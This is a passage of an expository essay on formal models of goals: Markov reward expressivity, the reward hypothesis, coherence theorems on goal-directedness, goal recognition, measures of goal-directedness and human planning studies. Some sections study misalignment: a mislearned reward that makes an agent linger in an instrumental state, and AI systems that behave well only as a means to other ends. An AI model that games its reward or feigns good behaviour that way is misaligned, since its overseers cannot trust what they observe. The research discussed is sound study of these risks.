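If food has priority, the restaurant comes first and the crêpes last. Ranking by the sum puts pizza first, with the crêpes and the restaurant tied for second. Leximin also puts pizza first but the crêpes last, because it compares the best-satisfied preferences first and the crêpes are the only plan that doesn't fully satisfy either preference. (In welfare economics, the rule called leximin starts with the worst-off.) The same likes and dislikes can therefore produce different rankings, so Claire has to choose the rule as well as the numbers.

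After each action, the planner PPlan rewrites the formula into a condition on the rest of the plan, a step called *progression*, so it doesn't need to build an automaton in advance. When the courier reaches D, for example, the promise formula becomes "eventually C, and keep any later promises". The rewritten formula serves the same purpose as the automaton's position. PPlan searches using A\* with an admissible estimate, so it finds an optimal plan.

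Temporal conditions can make the shortest plan longer than the number of states in the original graph, because the plan may have to revisit states. Even so, Bienvenu and colleagues show that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS problems without variables, as it is for ordinary goals.

Every preference in this language either ranks one of two plans above the other or treats them as equal. Schmidt (2016), in *Planning with Preferences, Specification and Search*, gives a case where this seems wrong. A traveller wants to see the CN Tower if the trip goes to Toronto and the Empire State Building if it goes to New York, and has no preference between the cities. Treating the two cities as equally good adds something the traveller never said. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better hotel in Toronto would make the traveller choose Toronto, but the traveller might still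 be unable to choose.

### Tasks that no reward on states and actions can express

The promise example showed that a policy may need memory. Even when a policy doesn't, the reward that would teach it sometimes does. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether a designer can always convey a task to a reward-maximising learning agent with a *Markov reward function*, which depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. They define a task in three ways.

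- **A set of acceptable policies.** In the main version, the reward has to make all of these policies tie for best. A looser version only requires each of them to beat every other policy.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** Some are better than others, and the designer may leave some pairs unranked.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories of a given length.** An example is to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that to reach a subgoal within twenty.

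"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that each kind of task it considers includes cases no Markov reward function can capture. In one case, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the agent's position, so it doesn't show which way the agent has been going.

A smaller example shows why this happens. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it presses a red or a blue button. The task is to press red in one room and blue in the other. The value of a policy is the sum of one number for its choice in the first room and another for its choice in the second. So, writing the choice in the first room first,

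V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue),

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. No reward on rooms and buttons can therefore express the task, even by the looser standard. If the state also records the last button pressed, the designer can simply reward each press that differs from it.

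Another kind of counterexample seems less troubling. The designer may want the agent to behave in a certain way in a state it never reaches. No reward can make a policy with that behavior score higher from the starting state, because the agent's experience is the same either way.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task, and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It first computes how often each relevant policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each requirement that one policy be better than another is a linear inequality, and a linear program can solve for the rewards. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state.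 It runs in polynomial time, but if the rewards have to come from a fixed finite list, the problem is NP-hard.

Whether a reward function can express a task depends on the environment. A task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to write one. In tests on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, almost every setting included some sets that no reward function could express. The share of sets that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This suggests that inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived examples, though the tasks people care about are not random sets of policies.

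*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result as the claim that every finite environment has an inexpressible task of the first kind. This claim is stronger than the 2021 theorem, and it can't be right for an environment with a single state, where the designer can reward only the acceptable actions.

Temporal logic removes some of these limits but adds others. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that temporal logic and reward machines can both express an ordering like the one for the two buttons. It also gives an ordering that Markov rewards can express but temporal logic can't. On a deterministic map, a single formula can only divide routes into those that satisfy it and those that don't, whereas travel times rank route A above B and B above C.

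### When goals reduce to summed reward

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They start from preferences over histories and lotteries over histories, rather than over policies. Two policies that produce the same histories are then equally good by definition, which rules out the counterexample with the unreachable state.

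If the preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, every history h has a utility u(h), and we can easily turn this into rewards by making the reward for each step the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. As with potential-based shaping, the terms in between cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But computing them can require remembering the entire history.

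A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose A and B are two possible futures and t is a step that could come before either. The condition requires

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. An earlier step may weaken the preference between two futures, or remove it, but may not reverse it. If B is the empty future, with utility 0, the equation becomes

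u(t then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A),

which is a reward for the step plus the discounted utility of what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if a Markov reward and a discount of this kind represent them. The discount may differ from step to step.

The promise breaks the fifth condition. Starting from S, the route through A is better than the one through C, but after a trip round the loop the order is reversed. Multiplying by numbers from 0 to 1 can't reverse a preference. Copying the states solves this because it makes "from S with a promise" and "from S without one" different futures, so the condition doesn't apply between them. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-button problem to the same condition.

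A limit on an average breaks independence instead. Suppose again that the courier may disturb at most 8 people per delivery on average and otherwise wants to be quick. Always taking C is better than always taking A, because A disturbs 10 people, which exceeds the limit, and C disturbs only 4. But the preference reverses if each option is mixed half and half with C. The mixture of A and C disturbs 7 people on average, which is within the limit, and takes 7 minutes, while C mixed with C still takes 10 minutes. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals in constrained MDPs can violate both independence and continuity.

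Later work has mostly disputed whether goals have to meet the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis gives up incomparable goals, like those of Schmidt's traveller. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed behaviour that the hypothesis was not designed to cover.

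*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) drops the assumption that preferences are transitive. It replaces the reward with a number for how strongly one state-action pair is preferred to another, and these preferences may form a cycle. Cycles can arise even if each person's preferences are consistent. If one resident ranks the routes A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No rewards can represent this, because A would need a higher total than B, B than C, and C than A. The paper's model includes ordinary MDPs as a special case, so it extends the usual framework without contradicting the theorem.

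### What a larger state costs

A defender of the planning model can handle the promise, the two buttons and many similar cases by adding whatever matters about the past to the state. Formally, this always works if the agent has a utility for every complete route and ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility. In the extreme case, each state is the entire history so far, and a value that seemed to lie in the route becomes a property of the end state.

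Memory doesn't help in every case. The limit on the average concerns how often the courier takes each route, so no single history violates it. The courier can track past deliveries and enforce a limit on their total, but that is a different goal, as the three-delivery example showed. A complete record of the past also doesn't make the majority's preferences transitive or help Schmidt's traveller compare Toronto with New York.

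Where adding history to the state does work, it can remove the advantage of searching a graph. A planner that works backwards from the goal G computes the distance from a state S to G once and reuses it for every route through S. If each state contains its whole history, no two routes lead to the same state, and the planner has to evaluate each route separately. With two choices at every step, thirty steps produce more than a billion histories.

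Enlarging the state also affects what an observer can predict. Suppose an observer has seen the courier leave S twenty times, taking A ten times and C ten times. A model that contains only the seven places can't explain this. If the courier took C exactly when it had visited D first, the model with 14 states explains all twenty trips. It also predicts that the courier will take C after five trips round the loop, even if nobody has seen that happen. A model with whole histories as states can fit the same trips by assigning each one a suitable value, but it predicts nothing about a sixth trip round the loop because that history is new. This is why critics say that values over whole histories can explain any behaviour.

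Adding a single fact can cause the same problem if the observer chooses it after seeing the trips. With enough candidates, such as the weather, the day of the week or the colour of the last car to pass, one will probably separate the trips through A from those through C by chance. The promise is more convincing if the observer proposed it before seeing the trips, or if it also predicts trips that weren't used to choose it. Haskell's rule for merging histories also helps, because a model that treats more histories as equivalent has to predict the same choice after different pasts more often, which makes it easier to find out if the model is wrong.

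## Which behaviour can be explained as planning towards an end state?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that values over whole histories can explain any behaviour. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, and an agent that behaved differently would score less. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises the utility function defined this way for it, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

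An observer who learns only that an agent maximises some utility function can't predict what it will do next. Assuming that the agent meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions doesn't help much. Most of them concern gambles, and when every result is certain they only require transitive preferences. An observer can always attribute transitive preferences to the agent by ranking the history it chose above the ones it didn't.

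Shah disputes the argument that a very intelligent AI system will make coherent choices, and therefore maximise expected utility, and therefore pursue goals. The last step doesn't follow if twitching also counts as maximising utility. Shah does expect a system that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it to pursue goals, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. But a robot could in principle predict the world very accurately and still only twitch.

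### Values over end states only

John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) that it matters what the utility is about. Suppose that only the state at some final time T has any value, and that nothing along the way does. Write u(s) for the value of ending in state s. The value of being in s at an earlier time t is then the best final value that the agent can still reach:

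V(s, t) = max over actions a of V(f(a, s), t + 1), with V(s, T) = u(s).

This is Bellman's equation without the cost of each step. The goal appears only at time T. At earlier times the equation is the same for every goal, so an observer can check an agent's stored values without knowing its goal. Suppose the courier's table gives S a value of 7 now, and gives A, B, C and D values of 3, 4, 6 and 2 one street later. At least one of these values is wrong, because the value of S should equal the best of the other four, which is 6.

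A mistake in the table doesn't always change what the courier does, though. Adding 1 to every number for one moment breaks the equation, but the courier only compares numbers for the same moment, so the choices stay the same. It's therefore safer to test the choices directly.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does this. It covers deterministic MDPs in which only the final state has value, and it allows the policy to depend on the time as well as the state. Some policies in such an MDP are not optimal for any final values, except for values that make every final state equally good. (Equal values make every policy optimal, so they explain nothing.)

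Suppose an agent in a ten-room house can move from any room to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. When it starts in room 1, it ends there, although it could have ended in room 2. If its policy is optimal, room 1 must be worth at least as much as room 2. Room 2 must also be worth at least as much as room 1, because the agent stays in room 2 when it starts there. The same argument applies to every pair of rooms, so all ten have the same value.

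The general proof, slightly rearranged, goes as follows.

1. Suppose the policy is optimal for some final values u. From any state at any time, it must then end in a final state at least as good as every other that it could have reached.
2. Draw an arrow from x to y if the policy, starting from some state at some time, ends in x although it could have ended in y. Each arrow means that u(x) ≥ u(y).
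3. If arrows lead from x to y and also back from y to x, perhaps through other states, then u(x) = u(y).
4. If arrows lead in this way from every final state to every other, all the values are equal. The policy is then optimal only for the trivial values.
5. Otherwise, put two final states in the same group if arrows lead from each to the other. There are at least two groups, and the arrows between them can't form a cycle, because a cycle would have merged the groups. It is therefore possible to list the groups so that every arrow between groups points down the list. Give each group a number, with higher numbers nearer the top. The policy is optimal for these values, and they aren't all equal.

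Steps 4 and 5 together identify exactly which policies have no explanation in terms of end states.

The contradictions can be less direct than in the ten rooms. Suppose an agent takes a cookie when the alternative is pizza, pizza when the alternative is a carrot, and a carrot when the alternative is a cookie. The arrows lead from cookie to pizza to carrot and back to cookie, so all three have the same value. If they are the only end states, no useful values explain the agent's choices. If the agent could also go hungry and never does, values of 1 for each snack and 0 for hunger fit everything it does. The observer can then attribute to the agent a preference for any snack over hunger, but no preference among the snacks.

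The theorem also applies to the twitching robot. Suppose its arm is on the left or the right, and at each step it can switch sides or stay, but it always switches. Depending on where the arm starts, the last step moves it from left to right or from right to left, although it could have stayed where it was. The two positions therefore have the same value, and the robot isn't aiming for either.

### What the theorem assumes

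The most important assumption is that the agent gets no reward along the way. If an observer can choose any rewards for the earlier steps, they can reward whatever the agent does enough to outweigh the final values, and Shah's construction works again. Wentworth and Lorell accept this. An agent that fails their test can still count as maximising something, but mostly things close to its present action.

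The courier's travel times are costs along the way, so the theorem doesn't cover the courier as it stands. But a similar test works if the costs are fixed in advance. If somebody walks past one café to reach another 3 minutes further away, the second must be worth at least 3 minutes more to them. If on another day they choose the first café when it is only 1 minute nearer, the second can be worth at most 1 minute more, so no pair of values fits both choices.

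The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in and what each action will do. Actions with random results are fairly easy to include, because the agent can compare average final values. Uncertainty about the current state is a bigger problem. Suppose an agent wants to end up in one particular room in a ring of ten but can't tell which room it is in. It can step left, step right or stay put. If each room is equally likely, moving doesn't improve its chances, so it may as well stay put. It then behaves like the agent with no goal, even though it has one. The proof fails here because the agent can't choose by the value of a state it can't identify. Such an agent may also have reason to leave itself a note instead of moving closer to its goal.

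The agent doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose it always gets within ε of the best final value it could reach. Then an arrow from x to y means that u(x) ≥ u(y) − ε. If the agent sometimes ends in x when it could have had y, and sometimes the reverse, their values can differ by at most ε. In the snack example, the values of two snacks can differ by up to 2ε, because it can take two arrows to get from one to the other. The longer the cycle, the more the agent can prefer one state in it to another.

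Many arguments for coherence involve a trader who exploits an agent's circular preferences by selling it a series of swaps until it is back where it started with less money. Critics reply that nobody will do this, or that the agent would notice and stop. The theorem doesn't involve a trader, so these objections don't apply to it. The agent in the ten rooms wastes its opportunities without anyone exploiting it, if it has any preference about where it ends up.

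### Routes that never meet

The routes through A, B and C all end at G. If instead only one route led to each end state, and the agent always started from the same place, every policy would pass the test. An observer could assign 1 to the end state on the agent's route and 0 to all the others. While the agent stays on its route, it is heading for the state with value 1. If something pushes it off the route, it can reach only end states with value 0, so any choice is optimal.

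If end states are described in enough detail, a preference for one route over another can be explained as a preference between end states. If the courier's van prints a log of the trip on arrival, "at G with a log showing A" and "at G with a log showing B" are different end states, and each route can be the best way to reach the end state with its own log. Actions arguably always leave similar traces in the physical world. A lie told today leaves some air molecules in slightly different places in 2050, so a preference for never lying is technically a preference about the state of the world in 2050.

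One answer is that no agent can observe such differences or use them to plan. At any measurable level of detail, many routes lead to the same state. Agents may also differ in what they would do about the log. An agent that only wants a clean log in 2050 can lie for years and then change the log, while an agent that objects to lying gains nothing by changing it. If nobody can alter the log, though, the two kinds of agent may behave identically.

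Many people care about conduct as well as outcomes. Suppose someone who wants to get out of debt works overtime for an extra 100, but hands in a lost wallet with 100 in it. If the end states record only the bank balance, working overtime implies that having the extra 100 is at least as good as not having it, and handing in the wallet implies that not having it is at least as good. The two balances must then have equal value, although this person wants to get out of debt. An agent that fails the test may therefore be pursuing end states badly, or it may also care about something else, and the test doesn't distinguish the two. Shah similarly argues that an AI system need not value only snapshots of the world.

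AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* answers Shah with an argument about waste. Two people who take turns driving towards different places won't get far in either direction. An agent with a more coherent strategy wastes less effort in this way, so on average it pushes harder towards its goals. That seems right for an agent that already wants certain outcomes. But it doesn't show that the twitching robot lacks anything, and the honest debtor would accept losing the 100 to stay honest.

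### Guessing the goal from part of a route

Knowing that some goal fits an agent's behaviour is less useful than knowing which one. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), use an ordinary planner to find out. The observer starts with a list of possible goals and some observed actions, O. For each goal g, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes those actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second,

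P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)),

where β is a positive number that expresses how strongly the agent favours cheaper plans. Bayes' rule combines this with the prior probability of each goal to give the probability of g after seeing O.

Suppose the dispatcher knows that the parcel is for C or G, considers both equally likely, and sees the courier take the street from S to C. Let β be 0.5 per minute.

- **If the goal is C,** every plan includes that street, so Δ is minus infinity and the probability of seeing it is 1.
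- **If the goal is G,** the cheapest plan with that street takes 10 minutes and the cheapest one without it takes 4. Δ is 6, and the probability is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05.

The dispatcher concludes that there is about a 95% probability that the parcel is for C. But the courier may be taking it to G while trying to disturb as few people as possible. The goal "G, disturbing at most seven people" would have explained the first street as well as C does, because the only route this goal permits goes through C. The dispatcher did not include this goal among the possibilities, and calculations that use only travel times cannot add it.

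To infer an agent's goal, comparing plans that include the observed actions O with plans that don't works better than asking whether O fits an optimal plan. Suppose an agent on a grid can't move diagonally, and its first move is up. Of three possible goals, one is directly above it, one is above and to the left, and one is above and to the right. The move is part of an optimal plan for all three. But an agent heading for the left or right goal could just as well have started sideways, while an agent heading for the middle goal had no equally good alternative. The middle goal therefore predicts the move better.

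The new method can also identify the goal of an agent that plans badly. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent on an 11 × 11 grid takes a roundabout path to one of six goals. Their earlier method accepted only goals with an optimal plan that fitted the observations, so it would have excluded all six. The new method rates A, B and C most likely for the first three steps, then C and D, and by step 11 only E, the correct goal.

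The formula simplifies the probabilities by considering only the best plan that includes O and the best plan that doesn't. If four plans tie as the best for a goal and only one of them includes O, the formula gives O a probability of 1/2, although 1/4 would be more accurate.

Ramírez and Geffner ran tests with 20 possible goals, each a word that the agent had to spell by arranging blocks. They showed the observer between 10% and 100% of the actions in an optimal plan. With exact costs, the true goal was always among the most likely ones, but after 10% of the actions an average of six goals tied for first place. The average fell to 2.23 after half of the actions and 1.13 after all of them. The ties were correct, because the actions so far supported those goals equally well.

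For route planning, Masters and Sardiña (2018), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain*, show that the observer can rank the goals from the agent's starting point and current location alone. If goals are ranked by how long a detour they imply, the time taken to reach the current location is the same for every goal, so the ranking depends only on each goal's distance from the current location and from the start. If the courier started at S and is now at D, E is 1 minute away instead of 2, while G is 7 minutes away instead of 4. E is therefore the better guess, however many times the courier has gone round the loop. This saves work, but it discards the record of the trip, which an observer needs if the courier keeps promises made at D.

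Most goal-recognition methods also assume that all goals are equally likely to start with. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2021) instead estimates an agent's preferences from earlier episodes where the true goal is known. The method uses *landmarks*, facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. In block problems with about 20 goals and 10% of the actions visible, adding the learned preferences raised accuracy from 21.9% to 67.9% for agents that always had the same goal, and to 43.9% for agents whose goals varied. But when every action was visible and goals varied, it lowered accuracy from 100% to 65.6%. This may be partly because the scoring counts a tie that includes the true goal as correct, and the learned preferences sometimes broke such ties in favour of a wrong goal.

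### Mistaking a means for an end

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour may not identify its values. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* (2024) points out that one policy can be optimal for many reward functions and that one reward function can have many optimal policies. For example, a courier who drives S→A→G may be minimising the total travel time or the time on the longest single street. If the city opened a route with three streets of 1.5 minutes each, a courier minimising total time would still take the 4-minute route through A, while one minimising the longest street would switch to the new route. Changing the map can therefore distinguish these two goals, but it can't distinguish a reward based on travel times from the same reward with potential-based shaping, as long as the potential also applies to the new streets.

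An observer can also think an agent wants something for its own sake when the agent wants it as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. To please her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

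A standard way of learning rewards from human choices systematically confuses reward with value. It assumes that people choose between short sequences of states by the rewards in those sequences, but people also consider what the last state will lead to. When they choose between single steps from the same starting state, the reward for that state cancels out, so the choice depends on the difference in value between the next states, which the method treats as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer sequences, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

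This can have severe consequences even if the mixture contains only a little of the value function. Their example has three states.

1. In the common state, which has a reward of 0, the agent can try to move on. Each attempt succeeds with a small probability, say 1 in 100.
2. The instrumental state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move to the terminal goal.
3. The terminal goal has a large reward, say 20, and sends the agent back to the common state.

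An agent that moves on whenever possible takes an average of 102 steps per round and earns a true reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the instrumental state is 1 instead of −1, because people value being one step from the goal. Under the learned reward, a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

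The learned reward guides the agent through the same states that a person would value, but it does not act as harmless shaping. The agent receives it again on every step, even while staying in one place, whereas potential-based shaping adds reward only when the potential changes.

The proof of severe misalignment covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar misalignment where the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often but can linger in states that are useful but unrewarding. A person watching the courier can avoid the mistake by changing the parcel's address. If the parcel has to go to C, the courier stops driving to A, which shows that A was only a means.

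### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

Two lines of work try to replace the yes-or-no test with a number. "Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments" compares two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a random reward for each transition, then chooses a policy that is optimal for those rewards. A policy's *coherence* is the probability of getting it the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way. A score above 1 means that the policy is more likely to come from optimising random rewards than from being picked at random.

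The twitching robot's arm has four possible policies, so the random method gives each one a probability of 1/4. Suppose the robot barely discounts the future. If staying on the left has a higher reward than staying on the right, it is never optimal to stay on the right for ever, and the same holds the other way round. The policy that stays put on both sides therefore has a coherence of 0. Always switching is optimal if the average reward for the two moves is higher than the reward for staying on either side. With uniformly distributed rewards this has a probability of 7/24, so always switching has a coherence of 7/6, or about 1.17. Settling on one particular side has a coherence of 17/12, or about 1.42. The twitching robot, which always switches, gets a respectable score because the moves themselves can have high random rewards.

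On larger graphs the ratio is hard to calculate, so the post trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. Its experiments use 10,000 random graphs with ten states and four actions per state, one of which always stays put. Half of the policies are random, and the rest are optimal for rewards on a random subset of the transitions, since rewards that are easy to specify seem closer to what people mean by a goal. The most useful clues were, in order, how often a policy stayed put, how many options remained open in the states it visited, and how long it took to enter a loop. Optimised policies tended to travel to a rewarding part of the graph and circle there. These clues may depend heavily on the random graphs and the choice of rewards.

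A follow-up post, *Measuring coherence and goal-directedness in RL policies*, reports that similar classifiers also worked on policies for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple test environments. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, extended the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on the error at one random word fragment in each text and others on the error at every fragment, by analogy with rewarding few or many transitions. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could distinguish the two groups, even when the copies were trained on a different set of mathematics problems. This isn't yet evidence that the sparsely trained copies are more goal-directed, because the classifier only detects how a copy was trained.

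The second measure is *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. For a given utility function, MEG works like this.

1. Construct a family of model agents that differ in how strongly they favour better actions. A single parameter sets this, from always choosing the worst action, through choosing at random, to always choosing the best.
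2. Find the model agent that best predicts the real agent's choices, measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each one.
3. Subtract the score of a model that chooses completely at random.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model agent does the same, so it predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the difference gives the mouse a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, as does one that always avoids it, because consistent failure to reach the cheese also counts as a sign that the cheese matters. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the MEG, and the MEG is 0 for anything the agent can't affect.

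The following table compares the two measures on the robot's arm. The MEG calculation assumes that the robot has one step left, that it starts equally often on each side, and that its goal can depend only on where the arm ends up.

| What the arm does | Coherence | MEG for final position |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays put | 0 | 0 |
| Settles on the left | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| Always switches | 1.17 | 0 |

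If the robot's goal may instead concern its own movements, always switching gets the maximum MEG of 0.69, because "it likes to switch" predicts the behaviour perfectly. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They avoid this triviality as the toy theorem does, by measuring goals over variables that exclude the actions. An observer who picks the wrong variables may also miss a real goal, so a low MEG means only that the observer has not found evidence of one.

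If the utility function is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a small grid where wind can push the agent over a cliff. The more often the agent acted at random, the lower both scores were. They then enlarged the goal from one square to four, which made it easier to reach. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching it was now weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score with an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better than the true one.

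Their theorem on means and ends shows that MEG has the same limitation as reward learning. If an agent can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, it appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. For example, if every route to G crossed one bridge, a courier who wanted to reach G would look at least as keen to reach the bridge. This helps an observer who only wants to know whether the courier has a goal, since they don't need to follow the van all the way, but not one who wants to know what the goal is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that behave well as a means to something else.

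A low score can also come from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. The score is 1 if the agent does as well as it can and 0 if it does no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks will build a worse tower than one that is good at it, but both can score 1. The comparison requires a separate estimate of the agent's abilities, and a score above 1 means that the estimate was too low.

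Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still want the cheese tomorrow. Each answer gives the mouse a different goal, and its behaviour over a few trips through one maze may fit all of them. With two mice, what one should do can depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. They conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

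That seems right, but observers can still agree on a good deal. Two observers who use the same states, the same list of goals and the same family of model agents will get the same MEG. If they disagree about whether the mouse wants cheese or only food, they can test it by putting bread in the maze.

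## Do people plan by searching?

Putting bread in the maze tests what the mouse wants. To test whether the mouse knows what its actions lead to, an experimenter can spoil the cheese. Psychologists call this kind of test *outcome devaluation* and use it to distinguish goal-directed action from habit.

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. Then, with no lever present, they made some of the rats ill after eating that food until these rats refused it. When the lever came back, these rats pressed it less than rats that still liked the food. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats could not have pressed less because they had learned afresh that pressing led to something nasty, which would have weakened even a pure habit. They must have learned separately that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad,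 and combined the two. Adams later found that rats with much more practice kept pressing even after the food had been made bad for them.

*Models of morality* contrasts model-based planning with a *model-free* system, which stores how well each action has turned out in a given situation. This takes much less computation than searching. But the system has no access to what an action leads to now, so it can favor an action whose outcome has lost its value.

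The courier's distances to the goal can become a store of this kind. Suppose the courier learns that S is 4 minutes from delivery and A is 2, then throws away the map. If the customer at G cancels the order, nothing connects the cancellation to the number for A, so the courier still sets off for A. A courier who kept the map can work out that the trip is now pointless.

Passing the test requires a stored model, but a single link from lever to food is enough, and a rat can use it without searching. The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires a slightly larger model. A person makes a first choice that usually leads to one of two second choices and occasionally to the other, and the second choice may be rewarded. If an unusual transition leads to a reward, a model-free learner repeats the first choice because a reward followed it, while a model-based learner switches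 because the other first choice usually leads to the place where the reward was. People do some of both. But the whole tree is small enough to explore exhaustively, as *distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out, so the task can't show how people cope with a large one.

Habits have also been harder to produce in people than in rats. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training failed to make people insensitive to devaluation.

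### How far ahead people look

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied planning in a larger tree, using a version of noughts and crosses on a 4 × 9 board where the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. The paper's model of a player works as follows.

1. It scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces and giving each pattern a weight. This is the heuristic.
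2. It takes the most promising line of play found so far, adds the possible next moves, and scores the positions they lead to. It passes the scores back up the tree, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them.
3. It drops moves that score badly.
4. It repeats this a random number of times and plays the move that then looks best.

The model also makes mistakes. Its scores contain noise, and before each move it randomly overlooks some of the patterns.

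With 40 people playing each other, the model predicted 40.8% of moves in games that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, far more than random guessing would. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared it with 22 alternatives and found that the model needed pattern-based scores, tree search and oversights to predict people's choices. Since players could also have memorised good replies, the researchers looked at what they did before moving. The size of the model's search predicted how long people took to move, with an average correlation of 0.35. In another experiment with ten people, the squares the model considered matched where players looked, with a correlation of 0.54. These correlations are modest, but there would be no reason to expect them from a model that only predicted moves.

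Thirty other people then played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth, the length of the best line in the model's tree, rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their rating rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46. The weights on the patterns didn't improve, perhaps because they were already good. A group of 1,000 mobile app users started with worse weights, and their weights, planning depth and rate of oversights all improved.

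Researchers have long disputed whether chess expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead (Gobet and Waters, 2023, *Searching for answers*). Both may matter in this experiment, since stronger players were also better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognising patterns faster lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper.

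The estimated depth of 4 to 6 moves is less reliable than the finding that depth increases with practice. Players report looking fewer moves ahead, and earlier studies also found lower depths. The model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. A version that stops sooner gives lower estimates, but they still rise with practice.

When people play a game for the first time, they seem to look only one move ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play games from a set of 40 new ones plus noughts and crosses, one round per game. One of their models scores each possible move by how much it advances the player's own line or blocks the opponent's, without considering later moves. Another searches about five moves deep and uses a more sophisticated score. On average, the one-move model gave people's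 actual moves about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did, and it was the component that best explained play in 37 of the 41 games. It did less well with noughts and crosses, which people already knew, and with games where completing a line loses.

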